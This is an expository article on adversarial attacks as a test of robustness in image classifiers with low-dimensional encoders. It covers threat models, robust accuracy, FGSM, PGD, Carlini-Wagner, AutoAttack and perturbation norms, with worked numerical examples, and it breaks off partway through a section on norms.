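# Adversarial attacks as a test of robustness in classifiers built on low-dimensional encoders

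## What does an adversarial attack test in an encoder and its classifier?

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change that makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel an input it would otherwise label correctly. The input is often a photograph, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers run such attacks to measure robustness, which is how reliably a model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs on purpose.

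Many classifiers work in two stages. An encoder condenses the input into a short list of numbers, called features, and a head predicts a label from them. For about a decade, researchers have made versions of the claim that a model that reduces an image to, say, twenty features is harder to fool than one that uses every pixel. They usually test this claim with adversarial attacks, but an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

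### The encoder and the head

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers. The encoder φ maps x to a feature vector z = φ(x), which has k numbers. The head h maps z to one score per class. These scores are the logits (class scores before their conversion into probabilities), and the model's answer is the class with the largest one:

f(x) = argmax over classes c of h(φ(x))_c

The head is often a single linear layer, h(z) = Wz + b. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) splits its networks this way. An encoder is low-dimensional when k is much smaller than d.

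In MNIST, for example, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) passed these images through two layers of 1,024 units each to produce k = 256 features, from which a linear head classified each image as one of the ten digits. They also built a version with k = 2, so that every image could be plotted as a point on a flat page.

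The simplest way to reduce d numbers to k is a fixed linear projection, z = Bx, where B is a matrix with k rows and d columns. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) takes B from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training data vary most and keeps the top k. On MNIST, the top 331 directions account for 99% of the variance. The labels are used only to train the classifier that follows the projection, not to compute B.

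A trained narrow layer learns from the labels. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) inserted one just before the head of a vision transformer, a type of image network, with an internal width of 384. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the inserted layer had between 20 and 100 units, while each input image had 3,072 numbers.

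Alemi and colleagues built a stochastic encoder, which outputs a probability distribution over feature vectors. The model then draws a vector z from that distribution. With k = 256 features, the network computes 512 numbers, a mean and a spread for each feature. Because z differs on each run, the same image may get different labels, so for some results they averaged the predictions over 12 draws.

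The last kind is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from its features. It is trained without labels, and the classifier head is added afterwards.

In all of these, the attacker changes only the input, from x to x + δ. The encoder maps the altered input to φ(x + δ), and the model errs if this new feature vector lies on the wrong side of one of the head's boundaries. The outcome depends on how far z moves and how far it was from the nearest boundary, and an attack on the whole model tests both together.

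### What counts as a failure

An adversarial example for an input x with true label y is an altered input x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Under one common norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. An attacker may seek a particular wrong label or accept any wrong label.

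The true label must also stay the same, since a model that reads a 3 as an 8 after someone has redrawn it as an 8 has made no mistake. The two formal conditions do not check this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the definition assumes changes this small do not alter the true class, and whether that holds depends on the norm and on ε.

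The budget is part of what security researchers call a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues insist on one even when nobody expects a real attacker, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute (anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole image). The right limits depend on the task. In an attack on a malware detector, the altered program must still do its damage, but it hardly matters how close it is to the original file.

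The attacker usually has white-box access, which means they know the architecture and all the weights and can compute gradients through both the encoder and the head. This setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. It is also the more informative test, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the converse does not hold. The principle allows for a stochastic encoder, where the attacker knows the distribution of z for any input but not which value the model will draw next.

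Robust accuracy then condenses the matter into one number. For n test inputs,

R(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

R(ε) is a worst-case measure because it counts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly for every permitted δ. At ε = 0, it equals clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. As ε grows, R(ε) can only fall or stay level.

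A classifier with high clean accuracy can have no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinarily trained image network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy is 0% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

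A closely related formula replaces the count of errors with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's scores favour the wrong class:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, f is the model's scores rather than its final label. The loss changes gradually where the label jumps, so a gradient-based search can use it. Neither formula is easy to evaluate. Average behaviour under random changes can be estimated from a few hundred or thousand samples, as Carlini and colleagues observe, but the maximum is taken over every point of a region in 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and for most networks nobody can compute it exactly.

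### Why random testing does not do the job

Two papers from 2013 set the pattern for later attacks. One is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), which first appeared in 2013 and took its problem from computer security. The attacker has a malicious sample and complete knowledge of the classifier, and changes the sample by following the gradient of the classifier's score towards "legitimate" while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Biggio, Corona and colleagues illustrated the method on handwritten digits and then used it to evade detectors of malicious PDF files.

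*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, gave adversarial examples their name. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

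One of the models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked when they introduced the term "adversarial examples" was a classifier built on an autoencoder with 400 features. It had a test error of 1.9%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.086 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, more than three times as large, caused errors on only 3.1% of those images, so a test with noise alone would have made the model look robust.

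It took somewhat larger changes to fool the autoencoder than to fool two ordinary networks in the same experiment, which were fooled by changes of 0.058 and 0.065. But those networks had last hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, so they passed the image through fewer features than the autoencoder did. The training differed too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dimension either way.

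Random testing misses adversarial examples because they are rare among the permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker can use a directed search instead, which may find one in a few dozen steps.

### A successful attack proves more than a failed one

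If an attack finds an altered image within the budget that the model mislabels, this proves that the model is not robust to changes of that size in the original image. Anyone can check the result by running the model on the altered image, without knowing how the attack works. A failed attack is less conclusive, because it shows only that one search, with its particular starting points and number of steps, found no adversarial example. There may be none, or the search may have missed many.

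It follows that an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy. Every input that is truly robust survives every attack, so the survivors of any one attack include all the robust inputs and possibly others. If R_A(ε) is the share of inputs still correctly labelled after attack A, then

R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε)

for every attack A that stays within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues make the same point about their own figures: someone may yet discover a stronger attack. Their 0% is an exception in one respect. Robust accuracy cannot be negative, so when an attack brings the survivors down to zero, the upper estimate is the exact value.

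A made-up example shows how the inequality works. A model labels 980 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 98%. A weak attack fools it on 380 of those, leaving 600 correct, and the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Someone else then runs a stronger attack under the same norm and budget, and the model labels only 50 images correctly. Its true robust accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 5%. The model was the same in both tests, and the first report overstated its robust accuracy because the attack was weak.

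Even the 5% is provisional. If the weak attack happened to fool the model on 10 of the last 50 images, only 40 survive both, and the estimate drops to 4%. This is why evaluators run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them. (Some papers report the attack's success rate among the images that the model first got right. For the stronger attack that is 930 out of 980, or about 95%.)

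*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a standard fixed set of attacks cannot distinguish between them. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) advises reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it, and not calling the result robustness. That paper concerns text classifiers, but its advice applies here too.

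Published evaluations have overestimated robustness in practice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nearly all of the original evaluations had included attacks designed for the particular defence, but the new attacks still cut the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the published figures. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate rather than an attack. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction.

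### Why a short feature vector might help

Compression could make a classifier more robust by limiting the input changes an attacker can use. If a fixed projection reduces 784 pixels to 20 features, x can change in 764 independent directions without changing z. Any part of δ in those directions has no effect on the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017) turned this idea into a testable prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. If adversarial examples depend on the minor components of the data, an attacker restricted to the first few components should need a much larger change to fool the model.

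Bhagoji and colleagues add a reason to think that the discarded directions are the ones most useful to an attacker. In a linear classifier with a weight for each principal component, a component along which the data vary little needs a large weight to influence the output. A component with a hundredth of the variance of another needs ten times the weight to have the same effect. The most efficient attack on a linear classifier, measured by Euclidean distance, pushes the input along the weight vector, so it changes the input most along the components with the largest weights. Removing the low-variance components therefore takes away the attacker's most effective directions, with only a small loss of information for the classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues extend this argument to neural networks only as an intuition.

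A second argument concerns how much information the features hold, which does not depend only on how many there are. Two features recorded to many decimal places can hold far more information about an image than 256 noisy ones. Naming one of ten digits takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Alemi and colleagues trained their encoder with the information bottleneck, an objective that penalises any information in the features beyond what predicts the label. They got their best results on MNIST with features that kept somewhere between 10 and 100 bits about the image. Because their encoder spreads each image over a region of feature space, they expected that small, idiosyncratic changes to an image would not easily pass through to the classifier.

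Both arguments are plausible, but they leave out how strongly the encoder amplifies the changes that get through. In the most extreme compression, k = 1, the encoder could have a single feature, z, that adds up all 784 pixels, half of them with a minus sign. Moving each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its sign then moves z by 7.84. If typical images of two classes lie closer together than that along z, an invisible change is enough to move an image from one class to the other, even though the attacker can affect only one number that the classifier receives. Barsbey and colleagues argue that some forms of compression make this worse by concentrating a network's sensitivity in a few directions. Stevinson and colleagues identify a different problem, that crowding many classes into few dimensions makes evidence for one class interfere with evidence for another.

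The hypothesis is that a shorter feature vector makes a classifier more robust. If two models are trained on the same data, attacked under the same norm and budget, and have about equal clean accuracy, the one with a smaller k, or with fewer bits in z, should have higher true robust accuracy. An attack that succeeds about as often on the compressed model as on the uncompressed one is evidence against this hypothesis. An attack that fails more often on the compressed model supports the hypothesis only to the extent that there is reason to believe the search for adversarial examples was equally good on both.

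## How does a gradient-based attack find an input that fails?

A gradient-based attack starts from an input that the model labels correctly and changes it in the direction that worsens the model's scores fastest. The attacker finds this direction by computing the input gradient, which is the list of d derivatives of the loss, one for each number in the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises.

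### The gradient passes through the encoder

When a model consists of an encoder and a head, the chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇_z L

The factor on the right, ∇_z L, lists the rate at which the loss changes with each of the k features. It depends on the head. J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian, a table with k rows and d columns in which each entry is the rate at which one feature changes with one input number. The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns, so the product has d numbers, one per pixel. Neural-network software computes the product with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

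The head therefore influences the input gradient only through k numbers, which are the weights in a sum of the Jacobian's k rows. With 784 pixels and 20 features, the gradient has 784 entries but always lies in a space of at most 20 dimensions. For a fixed projection z = Bx, the Jacobian is B itself, so this space is the same for every image. For a trained nonlinear encoder, the space changes from image to image and along the path of an attack. The Jacobian can also be close to zero at some inputs, which leaves the attacker with no useful direction to follow even though adversarial examples may lie nearby.

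### A single step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the rule from a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum w·x, adding η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, w·η is largest when η = ε · sign(w). For an input with n entries and weights of average size m, this shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with n even though the limit on each entry stays the same. They concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples simply because its input has enough entries.

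Suppose a linear encoder turns four inputs into two features, z₁ = x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = x₂ + x₄. The inputs can be any real numbers. The head computes a score, 0.25z₁ + 0.75z₂, and the model predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The gradient of the score with respect to the features is (0.25, 0.75). The encoder's transposed Jacobian copies the first number to x₁ and x₃ and the second to x₂ and x₄, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75).

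At x = (0.1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05), the features are (0.2, 0.1) and the score is 0.125, so the model answers A. All four derivatives of the score are positive, so to lower it, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from every coordinate. The altered input is (0, −0.05, 0, −0.05), its features are (0, −0.1), and its score is −0.075. The score has fallen by 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.2, and the model now answers B.

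No other change within this budget lowers the score further. In a linear model, each input adds its own weight times its own change, whatever happens to the other inputs, so the attacker can do no better than push each one to its limit in the harmful direction. A step of 0.0625 would have brought the score to exactly zero, so this input has no adversarial examples at any smaller budget. (Coin tosses would do much worse. Of the 16 ways to choose the four signs, only 3 change the answer at ε = 0.1, and with hundreds of inputs the random pushes mostly cancel out.)

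One step is not generally optimal for a nonlinear model, because the gradient at x accurately predicts how the score changes only close to x. For example, a classifier with one input u might have the score 10u² + 2u + 0.075 and again answer A when the score is positive. At u = 0 the score is 0.075 and its derivative is 2, so an attacker with ε = 0.2 steps down to u = −0.2. The score there is also 0.075, so the attack fails, but a smaller step to u = −0.1 would have succeeded because the score there is −0.025.

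FGSM still caused many errors in the networks of its time. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They noted that the method is exact for this model because it is linear. A maxout network, a nonlinear type then in use, misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples at the same ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the shortcut to work.

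### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, became the most common white-box attack. For a limit of ε per pixel, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ that differs from x by at most ε in every pixel.
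2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Take a step of size α: x̃ = xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)).
4. Project x̃ back to the nearest permitted point, and call the result xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

The projection is easy to compute for this kind of limit. If a pixel started at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and ε is 8, its permitted range is 92 to 108. If a step would take it to 111, the projection sets it to 108. The attacker also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 so the result is still an image. A Euclidean limit instead bounds the overall length of the change. Under this limit, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change if it exceeds the limit.

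In the one-input example, the attack starts at u = 0 and moves in steps of 0.05. The first step reaches −0.05, where the score is zero, and the second reaches −0.1, where the answer is wrong. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM as a one-step method for the same maximisation that PGD is used to approximate in many steps.

The random start matters because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. A search that always climbs will stop at the closest peak, and a different start may lead to a higher one. Testers therefore run the attack several times from different starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. If each run independently has a 30% chance of fooling the model on an image, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 97%. But if the gradients don't point in a useful direction and the chance per run is close to zero, ten runs hardly help.

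To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a model that withstands PGD would also withstand all such attacks.

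The conjecture has held up fairly well for the kind of network they built, but not in general. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Three years later, a stronger set of attacks lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The same attacks lowered the figures for several other defences by more than 30 percentage points, including some that their developers had tested with PGD. Similar final losses across restarts show that the search is repeatable, but every restart can still miss inputs that make the network fail.

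### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget in advance and looks for the worst input inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. For Euclidean distance, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, g, falls as the model gets closer to answering t. Write s_i for the logit of class i:

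g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of s_i(x′) − s_t(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, g reaches its minimum of zero as soon as t has the highest logit, and from then on only the size of the change matters. A larger κ makes the attacker continue until t leads by κ. This margin is useful because at κ = 0 another slight change may switch the label away from t, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, warns.

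The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search tends to leave the image unchanged. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST test, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, whereas values above 1 always did but with unnecessarily large changes. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, halving the range each time. In their main comparison, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, so attacking one image could take 200,000 steps.

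They also have to keep the pixels between 0 and 1. They avoid projection because it can disturb optimisers that remember earlier steps. Instead, they write the image as x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid image. To avoid poor local solutions, they restart from random points no further from the original than the best adversarial example so far. Finally, they round each pixel to one of its 256 possible values. Their changes are so small that rounding can undo them. If it does, they adjust single pixels until the attack works again.

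In the four-input example, the smallest Euclidean change that brings the score to zero is (−0.025, −0.075, −0.025, −0.075), with a length of about 0.112. It is proportional to the weights, unlike the sign step, which moves all inputs by the same amount. A minimum-distance attack also produces a curve of estimated robust accuracy against ε instead of a single number. The estimate at each ε is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε.

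### What the attacker should maximise

An attack needs a loss to maximise in place of the error count. The usual one is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For the true class y,

CE = log(Σ_i exp(s_i)) − s_y = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to y. If the head is linear and W_i is its row of weights for class i, the gradient at the features is Σ_i p_i W_i − W_y. This becomes tiny when the model is almost certain of the right answer, because then p_y is nearly 1 and the terms cancel.

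The logit margin avoids this by leaving out the probabilities:

margin = (largest logit of a wrong class) − s_y

The margin is the logit of the strongest wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. For a linear head, its gradient with respect to the features z is W_j − W_y, where j is the strongest wrong class and y is the correct class. The size of this gradient doesn't depend on how confident the model is. An attack on the margin pushes z straight across the boundary between the two classes, as far as the encoder allows.

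Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random target classes and the tanh variable, cross-entropy always produced an adversarial example, but the average change was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. Three objectives that used probabilities instead of logits succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. The average gradient for cross-entropy was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

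The margin has a weakness of its own, which is that its size depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the model's answers but makes the margin 100 times as large. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein divide by another difference of logits to remove the scale. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

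DLR = −(s_y − largest logit of a wrong class) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin to −200 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. This rescaling affects cross-entropy most, because in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero, and so does the gradient.

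Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks with the same search algorithm and each of the three losses in turn. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the DLR. The margin and the DLR were close on average, but on individual models the margin did as much as 21 points worse than the DLR, and never more than 5 points better. The DLR needs at least three classes, and the version that aims at a particular wrong class needs four. It cannot be used on a two-class head such as the one in the worked example, where the margin is the obvious choice.

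### Objectives defined on the features

An attacker can also ignore the head and work on the encoder alone. One way is to push the feature vector as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The search has to begin from a random point, because the squared distance is at its minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero. A greater problem is that z can move far without causing an error. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, each feature can move by up to 0.2 in either direction, so four corners are equally far from the starting point. Their scores are 0.325, 0.225, 0.025 and −0.075, and only the last changes the answer. An attacker who maximises distance alone may end up at any of them. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations of defences had used losses without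 this property. The distance z moves is not a consistent loss for attacking the whole classifier, though it does measure how far the encoder's features can move.

The alternative is to give z a destination. Sabour and colleagues proposed this in 2016, and *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes it as a constrained minimisation. The attacker picks an image x* of another class and solves

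minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x*)‖₂² with no pixel changed by more than ε

If the features of x + δ and x* match exactly, every head gives both inputs the same label, because a head receives only the features, so the attacker doesn't need to know the head. Tramèr and colleagues found feature matching effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples, and they classify it as a way to simplify an attack's objective.

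An exact match under this objective imposes k conditions on d free inputs. With a linear projection from 784 pixels to 20 features, 764 independent directions leave z unchanged. The attacker can adjust a matching change along these directions without losing the match, and so can choose the smallest one. A shorter feature vector imposes fewer conditions and gives the attacker more freedom. This counts against the idea that fewer features must make an encoder harder to attack, but it isn't conclusive, because even the smallest matching change may exceed the budget.

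The worked example has two conditions and four inputs. Let x* = (−0.1, −0.05, −0.1, −0.05), with features (−0.2, −0.1) and answer B. To match it, x₁ + x₃ must fall by 0.4 and x₂ + x₄ by 0.2. Even if the attacker splits the 0.4 equally, x₁ and x₃ must each fall by 0.2, twice the budget of 0.1. The best attempt within the budget ends at features (0, −0.1), which match x* in the second feature only. The score there is −0.075, so the answer has changed without a full match. Even when a matching attack ends far from its target, the model may still be easy to fool, because an error only requires z to cross a boundary.

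### AutoAttack

An evaluator who uses PGD has to choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and reports the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all four.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's variant of PGD that sets the step size automatically. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size α throughout. Croce and Hein observed that its loss then stops rising after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which give no better results, so the number of iterations is not a good measure of the attack's strength. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and reduces it as the search proceeds. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and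 99. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and searches more finely around it. Each update also retains part of the previous one, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

The four components are:

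- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations from one start, aiming at any wrong label.
- APGD with the targeted DLR, aiming separately at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also with nine targets. At each iteration, it treats the boundary between the true class and the target as flat and steps towards it.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients.

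*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. The patches get smaller during the search. Because the method only needs the model's scores, it still works when the gradients are useless. Unlike a test with random noise, it starts each trial from the changes it has kept so far.

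Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic defence models. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, the result differed from the reported accuracy by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Results for three of the CIFAR-10 models show why a single attack is not enough. The budget per pixel is 8/255 for the first model and a nearly identical 0.031 for the other two. The numbers are percentages of test images still classified correctly after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

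| Model | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Network with very large logits | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Network with an activation function that disrupts gradients | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

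On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the second, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the attack using cross-entropy loss is nearly useless, but the one using DLR loss works well. On the third, which has a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB finds no adversarial examples, while Square Attack finds most of them. In each row, the four attacks together do better than the best of them alone, because they fail on different images.

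Across all 49 models, APGD with the targeted DLR was the most dependable component. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack's fixed settings assume a deterministic model, and for randomised models Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB.

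### How reliable and how expensive the standard attacks are

AutoAttack is slow on robust models because every image that survives one attack goes on to the next. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured each component's contribution by switching the components on one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. On the first of three adversarially trained networks, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, APGD with cross-entropy fooled the model on 28.6% of the images, and adding the targeted version raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack fooled it on no further images, but the average number of forward and backward passes per image rose from 1,440 to 6,683. The other two adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern. Random starting points changed the results by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

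The fourth network used the gradient-disrupting activation function from the table. The two APGD attacks reached a success rate of 75.6% on it, and FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the rate to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full set when the gradients may be misleading. This advice is sensible for another adversarially trained network of a familiar design. It is risky for a new kind of encoder, because nobody knows beforehand whether its gradients are reliable, and unexpected successes by Square Attack are one way to find out.

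A different approach is to make the gradient search itself more efficient. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attack temporarily leave the permitted region, because a path outside it may lead to adversarial examples that a confined search would miss. The search tries several target classes and halves its step size α every 30 iterations. In each block of 30, the limit is ε + α instead of ε for the first ten iterations, and ε − α for a single later one. After every step, the algorithm clips a copy of the image back to the true limit ε and tests whether that copy fools the model, so every successful attack stays within ε.

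This attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for 95 of 105 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. It used on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. All the tests limited how much each pixel could change. The saving matters because AutoAttack needed about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor for the two highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models. The differences in accuracy were mostly small, and few of the published gaps exceed 0.3 percentage points. For the top model, the estimate fell from 73.71% to 73.59%.

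Pan and colleagues also tested the attack with only the relaxation removed. It then gave 73.71% for the top model, the same as AutoAttack, and came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on the other five models they tested. The relaxation seems to account for the slight gain in strength, and most of the saving probably comes from the rest of the design.

Pan and colleagues also reran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 images where it had failed and the new attack had succeeded. For 10 of the images, AutoAttack failed all 100 times, so repeating the standard test did not reveal adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

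The most extensive comparison of attacks is *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs each attack on the same collection of robust and ordinary models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), by the benchmark's developers, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, summarises the results. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks, for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for every attack. For each network, they plotted every attack's robust accuracy against ε, then built a best curve from the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and the best one, and a score of 100% means the two coincide. A perfect score doesn't rule out smaller adversarial changes that all 102 attacks missed.

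APGD was among the four attacks that consistently did best, but only when it was implemented soundly. It scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A gap this large could easily exceed any real difference between a 20-feature encoder and a 200-feature one. An evaluator comparing the two should therefore check the attack code on a model whose weaknesses are already known, then use that same code on both encoders.

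## What do the norm and the size of the perturbation imply?

The norm determines which changes to an image count as equally large. Switching norms can therefore reverse which of two encoders ranks as more robust, even when the images and the attack code stay the same.

### What each norm lets an attacker do

Attacks on images mostly use one of four norms. In their definitions, δᵢ is the change to the i-th of the d input numbers, each of which lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

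- ℓ₀ is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. The attacker may change a few pixels, each by any amount.
- ℓ₁ is |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the total amount of change. The attacker may spend it on one pixel or spread it over many.
- ℓ₂ is √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the Euclidean length. Because of the squares, one large change uses more of the budget than many small ones with the same total.
- ℓ∞ is the largest |δᵢ|. The attacker may change every pixel, provided that none changes by more than ε.

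(Strictly speaking, ℓ₀ is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

Suppose one attacker changes every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, which adds a faint texture to the whole image. Another turns seven black pixels white, which adds a small but obvious mark. The two changes are about equally large under ℓ₂ (2.8 and 2.65), but the mark is ten times larger under ℓ∞, and the texture is 112 times larger under ℓ₀.

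None of the four norms matches human judgement. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) object that such norms measure only the size of a change, regardless of its direction or the image, and that they capture blur, compression and occlusion poorly. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum requirement because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

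### The largest first-order gain

For a small change δ, the gradient g = ∇ₓL predicts how much the loss will rise:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

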